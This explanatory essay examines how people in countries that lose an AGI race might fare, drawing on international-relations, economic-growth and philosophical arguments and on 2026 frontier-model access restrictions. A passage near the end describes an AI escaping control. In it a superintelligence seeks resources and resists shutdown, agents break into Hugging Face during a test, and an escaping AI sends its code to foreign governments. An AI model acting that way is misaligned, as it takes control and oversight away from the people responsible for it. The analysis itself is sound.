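# If one country controls AGI: the standing of people in the states that lose, and how long it would last

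## What losing and second-class status mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Companies in the United States and China are working towards it, and some scholars of international politics think the first country to control it could become far stronger than all others. Most people would then live on the losing side, since about 96% of people live outside the United States and about 83% live outside China. Economics, history and political philosophy matter as much as computer science in working out what rights and income they would have, how long an inferior position could last, and which institutions could prevent it.

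Writers define these terms differently. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set a slightly higher bar for AGI, the level of the most competent humans, and mention that a few researchers think it has already arrived. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap could be as wide as the one between people and frogs. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot conceive of. They reply that viruses were dangerous even when they were hard to conceive of, before modern medicine. The Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports, so the phrase may mean any AI when it appears in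 a US government document.

AGI is nation-controlled when one government, or a bloc under its lead, decides what the most capable AI does and who may use it. A private company may own the servers, as long as the government has the final say on both matters. If this control makes the country or bloc much stronger than all others, it is the dominant state, and every other country is a losing state, whether it was a rival, an ally or a bystander. These definitions assume that the AI does what its controllers want. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence might escape control and rule by itself, in which case the winners of the race would also lose.

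### Who builds frontier AI, and who directs it

Private companies build frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. In the United States the leaders include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and none is far ahead. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing on 30 November 2026 that US frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek significantly narrowed the gap with them over the summer, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

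Washington exerts only light control over its AI companies. The companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in late September. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that on 4 October President Trump put Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The force has 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology, and MeriTalk reports that it is considering requiring developers to report incidents. At the end of November there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to an Axios report that appears in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). By then Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, was asking Congress to let the government halt the development of dangerous models, which was more control than the state had taken. But the fear of becoming a losing state already shapes policy, before any country has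 won. Amodei would not go as far as a full pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", a line from his essay quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Beijing controls AI more tightly. Chinese AI companies work under content controls and a licensing regime. Leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to travel abroad, and The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that the requirement now covers some of their spouses and children. A draft rule described by The Straits Times would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. It would restrict exports of the core technology of models trained on data the state considers sensitive, if those models have at least two trillion parameters (the numbers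 that training adjusts) or rank among the world's top ten. The draft does not cover open-source technology already in the public domain. This matters a good deal to foreigners because many Chinese companies publish their models' parameters for anyone to use.

Neither arrangement is nation-controlled AGI as defined above, because companies in both countries still make most of the decisions about what to build and whom to serve, but both may be close to it. *AGI and World Government*, a 2026 note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a government starts with far more force than any company on its soil, can watch what the company does, and can take it over or threaten to. A 2025 forum post, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, describes how the process might begin, with a couple of officials who visit each laboratory, ask politely to follow its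 progress, and could use export law if it declines. According to the same post, the US government slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and of missiles moderately, but failed to control cryptography. Software resembles cryptography more than plutonium, which is a reason to doubt that a government could keep AGI to itself even if it took charge of the companies.

### Three ways to lose, and three kinds of loser

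Losing need not involve a war. Forethought lists things that the first project to reach superintelligence might be able to do, and they include disarming every other military without bloodshed and manoeuvring other governments into compliance without using force at all. The note calls this speculative, and also allows for the possibility that competitors soon catch up and not much happens. If it did happen, the change would be one of kind. States today have no common superior, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy, and Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could take world politics "from anarchy to hierarchy". (Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination is a decisive strategic advantage.) A hierarchy can leave the countries at the bottom in quite different positions:

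| Way of losing | Who makes the law | What the inhabitants can vote on | What limits the dominant state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annexation or occupation | The dominant state | Nothing, unless it grants them citizenship | Its own constitution and public opinion |
| Client status: formal independence, but the main choices need another state's consent | The local government, within limits that the patron sets | Local matters, and leaders whom the patron will accept | The patron's interest in a quiet client |
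| Being outgrown: full sovereignty, but a shrinking share of the world's wealth and power | The local government | Everything at home, nothing about AGI | Whatever the country can still offer or withhold |

The rows are not ranked by how bad they are. Annexation is the most violent of the three at the start, but it is the only one that could end with the losers voting in the dominant state's own elections. People in a client state keep their flag and parliament but may never get that vote. A country can also move from one row to another gradually, with no clear date for the change. For example, a sovereign government may come to clear each large decision with a foreign capital because it suffered for its last refusal.

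What losing means also depends on the kind of country. A defeated rival had its own AI programme and perhaps nuclear weapons, so the dominant state has the strongest motive to disarm it and keep watching it. An allied middle power (a country with a strong economy and some strategic assets but no leading AI developer) starts with treaties, goodwill and something to sell. It will most likely become a client state or face the slow exclusion that the policy writer Anton Leicht calls the "permanent periphery". A poor country threatens nobody, so it may escape coercion, but it has little to bargain with and may fare badly in every other respect. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists weaknesses that could leave such countries exposed to harm from AI: weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict, high trust in technology,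 and economies that depend on exporting the products of cheap labour. The first of the six effects it considers is a harsher economic life. Being outgrown could therefore mean absolute decline for a country that never entered the race, while a rich ally might only grow more slowly than the leader.

### Four tests of second-class status

Second-class status is a lasting inferior position in legal rights, political voice, claim to income, or protection from coercion. A person can be equal to others in some of these areas and inferior in the rest.

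- **Legal rights.** Can she enforce her rights in a court, including against the state that has the most power over her?
- **Political voice.** Does she have a vote, or some other share of control, over the decisions that most affect her life?
- **Claim to income.** Is her income hers by right, through ownership, work or law, or does it arrive because somebody chooses to send it?
- **Protection from coercion.** If a stronger state wanted to force her or her government to do something, would anything stop it or make it pay a price?

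A hypothetical nurse lives in a country of ten million people, fifteen years after another state gained control of AGI. She is rich by today's standards, and her medical care is better than any available now. She works two days a week because she likes it. Her country has honest courts and free elections, and no foreign soldier has ever entered it. But half of its budget comes from an annual payment by the dominant state, and its hospitals, power grid and banks run on AI that the dominant state hosts and can switch off. The payment has never been late, and nobody has ever threatened to stop it.

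A citizen of a losing state can enforce her legal rights against her neighbours and her own government, but not against the dominant state, whose courts will not hear her. She can vote, but her parliament cannot settle the questions her way of life depends on. Her income is large, but she has no legal claim to it. If a payment failed to arrive, she could only ask for it, whereas a pensioner could sue. Nobody coerces her, but if the dominant state changed its mind, no army, rival power or treaty would deter it. She passes half of one test and fails the rest, although she is better off than almost anyone alive in 2026.

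### Has she lost anything?

On a welfare view, what matters is how well a person's life goes, as measured by her health, her comfort and the satisfaction of her wishes. By that measure the nurse has lost very little, but she faces a risk that grows the longer the arrangement lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that the dominant state has a 1% chance each year of cutting her country off. The chance that it does so at least once in *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% over ten years, 39% over fifty and 63% over a hundred. So even somebody who cares only about welfare should want to know how long the arrangement will last and what keeps the yearly risk low.

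The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that she is already unfree, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defined freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with you, even power they choose not to use. His standard example is the slave of a kindly master. Even if the master never gives a harsh order, the slave is unfree because everything he enjoys depends on the master's mood. In "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010), Pettit applied the idea to whole peoples and argued that citizens are not fully free if another state can interfere with their own state at will.

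Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the older idea of freedom as the absence of interference, disagreed. They argued that a person's freedom is reduced by the probability of interference across the things they might do, so a power that its holder will almost certainly never use hardly reduces it at all. Pettit had a good reply. If a low probability were enough, people could make themselves free by flattering the powerful, since flattery lowers the odds of punishment. The nurse's government would have every reason to do this. It would drop the bill that might annoy its patron and discourage the newspaper that criticised him, and an observer who counted only the patron's acts of interference would find none. To me, too, that seems more like obedience than liberty, and people would feel the loss long before any payment stopped.

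In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argued that egalitarians should care less about who holds how much and more about whether people relate to one another as equals, an approach now known as relational equality. Her later work identifies three kinds of hierarchy that destroy such relations, in which some people command and others obey, only some people's interests count, or some people are esteemed and others held in contempt. A generous transfer removes none of these hierarchies, and can deepen the third if the recipients come to look like dependants. Proposals for sharing AGI can overlook this. Forethought favours a project under a coalition of democracies, with major benefits for the countries outside and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. It reasons that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude,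 while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion is a gain of only one. That may be fair as a point about the diversity of moral views in charge, but the people left out of that last step include nearly everyone who would be second-class in Anderson's terms.

Using Anderson this way is difficult because she wrote about citizens of one democratic state, and philosophers disagree about whether people in different states owe each other equality at all. Thomas Nagel, in "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), argued that the demand for equality arises only among people who live under a common coercive authority. But by his argument, the more a dominant state governs foreigners in practice, the harder it becomes to say that they are outside its authority and have no claim to equal treatment.

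A more practical reply is that small states already live like this. Uruguay could not stop Brazil's army, and Iceland has no army of its own, yet their citizens live well and do not think of themselves as anyone's slaves. In "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017), Thomas Simpson argues more generally that a large enough group could always combine to overpower any person, so if the mere power to interfere makes people unfree, nobody has ever been free. The reply does show that subordination comes in degrees, which depend on what the stronger state would lose by interfering as well as on whether it could. A strong state that bullies a small one today may drive it towards a rival power, lose trade and allies, and need many soldiers for an occupation. AGI might remove all these deterrents together. A state that could automate over 99% of its economy, build an army quickly and disarm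 its rivals, as Forethought thinks possible, would need neither the small country's workers nor its goodwill, and the small country would have nobody else to turn to. If rivals kept pace, or if the dominant state still needed foreign factories and minerals, the nurse would be in much the same position as an Icelander today.

### How long is "long"?

The damage also depends on duration, and writers on AGI often say "permanent" when they have shown something much shorter. Most adults outlive a subordination of about a decade. They remember the earlier order, and the officials, officers and firms that could restore it still exist. A subordination that lasts several generations, say 75 years or more, outlives everyone who was an adult when it began. By then property, schooling and borders have settled around it, and ending it means building a new order. Subordination with no foreseeable end,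 usually called lock-in, is a still stronger claim. It requires that nobody can point to a process likely to end it, such as the spread of the technology, a revolt or a change of mind in the dominant state.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, cited by Rendall and colleagues, think AI development will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if it continues without an agreement to slow down. If they are right, a dominant state that held its lead for only ten years would have time to decide who owns what and who may build which weapons, and those decisions could outlast its lead.

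## How a lead in AI could become dominance over other countries

Leads in technology are common and usually temporary. A lead in AI would make a country dominant only if it got so far ahead, by force or by growth, that other countries could no longer catch up or resist. At the extreme, it would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. This depends only on what the leader is able to do, so a government could hold it for decades while leaving every other country alone.

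### The military route and the nuclear obstacle

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that a state whose economy and weapons pulled far ahead through AGI could conquer any other country. Before 1945, a large economy could pay for a large army, which could usually take over a weak country. James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), follows Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a country can use them on an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with either, yet nobody can safely invade it.

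To dominate a nuclear-armed rival by force, a state with AGI would have to destroy the rival's weapons before launch or intercept nearly all of them in flight. Some analysts reviewed by Rendall and colleagues fear that AI could make either possible, by tracking submarines and mobile launchers or by running a leak-proof missile shield. Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

A disarming strike has to find and hit submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried stores at almost the same moment. Suppose the rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99.9% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. The attacker would not know that the figure was 99.9%, because nobody can rehearse such an attack, and Fearon does not see how AGI could estimate it reliably. The defender can make the task harder by using decoys and by choosing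 where its forces go with a coin toss, which no intelligence can predict without seeing the coin. A cyberattack on the launch network might work for a while, but the defender can disconnect the network from all others and verify orders with paper code tables.

A simpler weakness of a missile shield is that it can't stop bombs delivered by other means. A state that expected its missiles to fail could hide small nuclear devices near an enemy's ports, or smuggle them in as traffickers smuggle drugs. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them to attack Russian airfields. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worried about American missile defence. Fearon concedes that he has no countermeasure to offer if AGI could brainwash or blackmail a country's officers and leaders, though he adds that everyone might then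 have bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

Fearon's argument is weakest on timing. Countermeasures can take years to build, and he accepts that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike against forces that don't adapt. How fast the threatened state reacts depends on its politics and its armed services. If a century of technological progress happened in a decade, the state's countermeasures might be obsolete before they were ready.

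Rendall and colleagues write that speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. If so, this supports neither side, because nobody can conclude that a superintelligence could or could not disarm Russia. Fearon compares arguments of this kind to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go.

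Mistaken beliefs about AGI could also lead to war. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, argues that peace depends on what leaders think AGI can do. A government that expected to lose its deterrent next year might attack this year, even if that expectation was wrong.

Even if Fearon is right, his argument covers only the nine countries that have nuclear weapons. He writes that AGI would make armies better at taking territory from countries without them, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Once several states have AGI, he expects it to help defenders more than attackers, because attackers must cross open ground. But a losing state may have no AGI to defend itself with. Nuclear weapons also protect a country only from attack. North Korea is secure but very poor, and a nuclear power that fell far enough behind could end up the same way.

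### Outgrowing everybody else

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), looks for a route to dominance that involves no aggression and breaks no international norm. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two of them grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes, so an economy eight times the size of its neighbour's stays eight times the size. Davidson thinks AGI could end this stability. A rich country can already buy more machines, but it cannot quickly make more workers. Once AI and robots can do all the work, it can. Output pays for more artificial labour, the labour produces more output, and growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. (He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.)

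He describes this growth with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. The equation implies that an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its size, so an economy that is eight times larger grows eight times as fast. For economies of size 8 and 1, with k = 0.00125 and time in years, it gives:

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
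|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 50 | 16 | 1.07 | 15 |
| 90 | 80 | 1.13 | 71 |
| 99 | 800 | 1.14 | 701 |

The larger economy starts with growth of 1% a year, reaches 10% by year 90 and 100% by year 99. In year 100 the equation divides by zero, so it cannot describe a real economy for that long. Davidson's argument only requires this kind of growth to last until output doubles every couple of years. The dates mean little, because a larger k would fit the same increases in output into a decade. The smaller economy keeps growing and is 14% larger in year 99 than at the start, but by then it is about one seven-hundredth the size of the larger one.

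The two economies in this example do not trade, but real ones do. When countries trade, what matters is the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the rest of the world would outgrow it if every country had the same technology and the others traded among themselves. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. A country with a bare majority would increase its share only slowly. By the same equation, 90% of the way to the point where the equation breaks down, a country that began with 51% of world output has 58%, and one that began with 70% has 93%.

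A single country might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (A 25% share cannot grow eightfold, but if the ratio of American to foreign output did, it would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73%.) China might pass half instead if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so a bloc starts much closer to dominance than any single country, and much would depend on which countries it let in.

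No country makes everything it needs, and chips are the clearest example. To produce advanced chips alone, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, already knows. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would be expensive, and imagines output falling to a third of its previous level everywhere. But a country that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half after it. It could also use the threat of a break to get a trade deal that protected its lead, or withdraw from trade gradually. If output began doubling every year, or even every week, it would soon recover. This argument works only if the damage is even across countries. If the leader lacks a part that only others can make, it may lose far more than they do, and countries such as the Netherlands would have bargaining power.

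### Copying, and who could stop it

Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection from technological diffusion, the spread of a technology through trade, copying, leaks or theft. Copying a technology is easier than discovering it, which is how Japan and China could grow much faster than the United States while they were catching up. AI has followed the same pattern. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the announcement and one graph made similar systems much easier to build. DeepSeek copied and improved American training techniques for its R1 model. Customers can also train another AI system on the answers of one they buy access to, or take apart a robot they buy.

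To stop AI from building up industry abroad, the leading country's government would have to forbid sales that make its own country richer. Take a German factory in a world where American companies have built AGI. The companies have the ideas, but the machines, materials and skilled workers are in Germany, so they profit most by selling the AI's services there. The AI shows the German workers how to make robots, which then make more robots in Germany. If several American companies compete for the business, the German owners may keep most of the gain. Because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, Davidson expects most of the new machines to be outside it too. A ban on such sales would cost American companies a lot of revenue and might drive their customers to Chinese competitors.

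A small group that had seized power in a coup, and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy, might make that effort. Davidson thinks the most likely candidate is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extended today's controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian states. But the members of a bloc would have to trust each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25, and partners who foresee this may refuse to begin. Davidson replies that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold the bloc together. A single country is less exposed to this problem because its government can stop a region from breaking away.

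His conclusion is tentative. The leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated attempt to block diffusion, and he does not know whether it would. (He adds that a leader could make a temporary lead permanent by seizing resources in space.)

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, replied in the comments that blocking diffusion might take little effort. He argued that secrets escape today because the people who know them talk, change jobs and spy. Once AIs do the research, no human would need to know the secrets, and it is easier to keep AIs quiet than an industry full of people. Imitators without AI help would also work at human speed. If the leader was innovating a hundred times faster than today, a rival that took a year to copy a product would end up behind by the equivalent of a century of progress at today's pace.

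Davidson answered that the imitators would have AI too, and that companies reveal more by selling and publishing than spies steal. Kokotajlo replied that an AI six months behind the best might be of little use in such a fast race. Davidson largely agreed, but expected progress in software to level off before most of the new factories and robots were built, which would give Germany time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects software and industry to grow rapidly at the same time.

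Which of them is right depends mainly on how fast factories and robots can reproduce themselves. If a country's physical capital doubles once a year, a six-month lead makes it about 41% larger, far too little to turn a quarter of the world's capital into more than half. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as large. Davidson once estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, though he later thought faster doubling more plausible if a burst of progress in software came first. No national economy has come near either speed.

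The same arithmetic applies to whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. In Davidson's example, the company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company needs nine doublings to overtake it. If the company has nine months before a competitor matches its AI, it must double its capital every month. Davidson thinks this is unlikely. A company would find it easier than a country to refuse trades that helped its rivals, but its own government would have strong reason to step in before it grew so powerful.

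### What RAND's simulations add

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026), of the research organisation RAND, put these rival speeds into a single model and varied them. He defines a country as having a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead and nothing a follower could realistically do will restore the balance in time. The term describes resources, and he states that it does not imply the power to coerce anyone.

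The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, which differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and the hardware they have to run it. When investment is slow to adjust, they also differ in other capital. Together these gaps determine the gap in income per person. The gaps reinforce one another. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use yields data and experience that improve the AI. Higher income pays for more data centres, which allow still wider use. AI may also speed up AI research directly, a process known as an intelligence explosion. Imitation and saturated markets narrow the gaps.

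When hardware is plentiful and the head start has worn off, two equations decide the outcome. In simpler letters than Sytsma uses, with x for the gap in quality and z for the gap in use, they are:

yearly change in x = p·x + b·z

yearly change in z = r·x + q·z

If p and q are negative, each gap tends to close by itself. A p of −0.14, for example, would halve the quality gap in about five years. The number b measures how much use improves quality, and r measures how much quality encourages use. Even when p and q are both negative, the lead widens if b·r is greater than p·q. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, p and q are both −0.2, so the follower copies quickly, but b and r are both 0.9. The leader still pulls ahead, because b·r is 0.81 and p·q is only 0.04. In another, AI progress has stalled, with p and q at −0.25, b at 0.05 and r at 0.1. The follower catches up, because b·r is only 0.005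 and p·q is 0.0625.

At first, scarce hardware holds the leader back by limiting how much AI it can run. But if the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres faster than the follower can, the scarcity will protect its position.

The income figures rest on the strong assumption that AGI can fully replace human labour. Sytsma calculates the workforce by adding AI workers to the number of people, counting each AI worker as 1 to 16 people depending on its productivity. An AI that never stops works about 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week, and he allows for it to be up to four times as efficient. Since no task requires a person under this assumption, a country can keep adding AI workers without running short of human ones. He also derives a version in which AI can't fully replace people. The income gap then differs in size and timing, but a decisive advantage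 is still possible.

He ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run and drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment adjusted either quickly or slowly. Of all runs, about 21% converged towards parity and 79% diverged. In 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which would take a growth rate about 26 percentage points higher every year for two decades. In the other 28%, the gap was self-widening, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer, a difference found between many neighbouring countries today.

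A longer head start barely changed the share of runs that diverged, but it made the divergence more extreme. With fast investment, the share that reached a 100-fold gap rose from 45.8% after a three-month head start to 62.0% after a 24-month one. With slow investment it rose from 38.8% to 58.4%.

These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for p, so they are not the odds that a dominant state will emerge. He drew p evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which made it positive in about 62.5% of the draws, meaning that AI progress fed on itself even before any other feedback. The top of that range has no historical precedent. He derived it from estimates of how much automated research could speed up software, then assumed that half of software progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had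 a positive p. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without a positive p, only 82, or about one in twenty, reached that gap. The results therefore depend mostly on whether AI can accelerate its own improvement while the leader keeps the gains from spreading, which is close to what Davidson and Kokotajlo were arguing about. The model also leaves out trade in goods and services between the blocs, so it cannot account for the German factory.

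Sytsma then tested whether the follower could change the result. He took the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap, went back to the point when the leader was five times richer, and changed some of the numbers to imitate two policies. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more hardware. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other markets through measures such as technical standards and procurement rules. The table shows how many of these runs no longer reached a 100-fold gap by year 20.

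| Policy and strength | AI progress feeds on itself | AI progress does not feed on itself |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

In the explosive runs, where AI progress feeds on itself, delay makes denial less effective. Strong denial prevents the 100-fold gap in about 25% of these runs if the follower acts early, but in only 11.5% if it waits until the leader is five times richer. In the other runs, delay also makes weak and medium denial less effective, but strong denial works about as well if it starts a little later. Sytsma's general conclusion that early action beats stronger action later therefore fits the explosive runs better than the others. Denial's failure in the explosive runs is also partly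 a result of his test setup, in which even strong denial lowers p by only 0.06, although p can be as high as 0.5.

The model does not show who could carry out such a policy. The follower would have to restrict the chip supply of an economy five times richer than its own. A coalition that included the Netherlands and Taiwan might manage it, because the leader would need what they make, but most losing states have nothing comparable to withhold.

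### If no state dominates, or if people lose control

If other countries can copy advances in AI as fast as the leader makes them, no single country would dominate the world. Several would have comparable AI, and a country with none could choose among suppliers and use their competition to get better terms. Its people might still be much poorer than those in the leading countries, and two blocs could each dominate their own client states. Fearon expects the most worrying effects of widespread AGI to come from individuals and small groups who use it to make biological or chemical weapons or to spread distrust. He hopes that the United States and China will find a common interest in restricting such uses, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But in that case a few states kept nuclear weapons and asked the rest to go without them, and a joint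 American and Chinese limit on AGI could divide the world in the same way.

In both Davidson's argument and RAND's model, AI does what its owners want, so neither covers the loss of control that Rendall and colleagues warn of. A superintelligence could harm people without hating them, as a side effect of pursuing its goal, and almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also cite incidents such as OpenAI's agents breaking into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 as evidence that current systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They think a race for dominance makes loss of control more likely because AGI can be built more quickly without regard for safety.

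Americans, Chinese and everyone else would then be in the same position, with no vote, no court to appeal to and nothing to bargain with. Losing states might help to bring this about. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaping AI could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. A government that had just seen its rival gain a lead too large to close would be an obvious choice.

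## Who gets access to the best AI

A country will probably depend on AI that somebody else controls long before its government becomes that desperate. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht counts 193 countries that have no frontier developer of their own to tax or regulate. Companies in these countries rent frontier AI. A bank in Lisbon, for example, sends requests to an American company's data centre and gets answers back, but the model never leaves the company's computers. An American tractor would keep working in Portugal for years after an embargo, but a rented model stops working as soon as the supplier blocks the account, which the supplier's government can order it to do.

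This kind of dependence does little harm at first. If *s* is the share of a country's output that relies on rented AI, and *d* is the fraction of that output lost when the AI is gone, a cut-off reduces total output by *s* × *d*. Both tend to rise over time, *s* because firms find more uses for the AI, and *d* because they lose the staff and habits they would need to work without it. Having another model to switch to lowers *d*. The table uses invented figures, with *d* at 60% for a country that has no substitute and 10% for one that does.

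| Share of output that relies on rented AI | Output lost without a substitute | Output lost with a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 12% | 2% |
| 50% | 30% | 5% |

A government that could take away 30% of another country's output would rarely need to say so.

Suppliers have reasons to restrict access even if nobody wants to coerce anyone. Leicht names three: rivals can train their own models on the answers they buy, criminals can misuse the model, and there may not be enough computing power for every customer. Suppliers can easily respond to all three by serving trusted customers first. For an American company under pressure from its own government, those customers will mostly be American.

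### The restrictions of 2026

Leicht argues that who gets access to the best AI became a practical question in 2026. The record mostly supports him, but he leaves out some details that make the year look better for foreigners.

On 7 April Anthropic gave a chosen group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners, all American, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself. More than 40 unnamed organisations also got access. Leicht writes that the first list had no firms or governments from outside the United States, which is true of the published names. However, the British government's AI Security Institute also evaluated the model before the launch, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. Elsewhere in Europe, Politico interviewed officials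 from eight national cybersecurity agencies, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, and it had not been able to test the model.

Later that month Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of about 120, and the White House objected. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* reports that officials were concerned about security, and that some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the newcomers without hampering the government's own use. *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) reports that an administration official confirmed the objection. For other countries, the concern about computing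 power matters more than the one about security, because it would apply even to a customer Washington trusted completely.

The objection delayed the expansion but did not stop it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, roughly twice as many as the White House had opposed. The first group had by then been using the model for about two months. Anthropic had also offered access to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The two sides were still settling the terms, and Mediafax reports that one open question was how much access to European systems Anthropic would get in return.

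Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to new models. Leicht describes it as giving the US government exclusive access for up to 30 days before public release. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is milder. It sets up a voluntary framework, under which the government gets access up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" rather than before the public, and it does not authorise mandatory licensing. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Gold's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (2026). The process for choosing the trusted partners may matter more to foreigners than the length of the wait. The order invites developers to choose them together with the government, so Washington would have a say in which foreign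 hospitals or power companies could prepare for a dangerous model before everyone else had it.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government issued Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and was on general sale. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

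The government and the company disagreed about whether the order was justified. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details, but officials seemed to believe that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Foreign customers had no part in the dispute, had broken no rule and got no warning.

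The controls lasted 18 days. By 27 June the government had let certain American organisations use Mythos 5 again (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and closer cooperation. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the less restricted Mythos 5 was at that point available only to selected US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (quoted in Fortune, 2026). AI researchers usually use the word to mean that a model does what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people generally.

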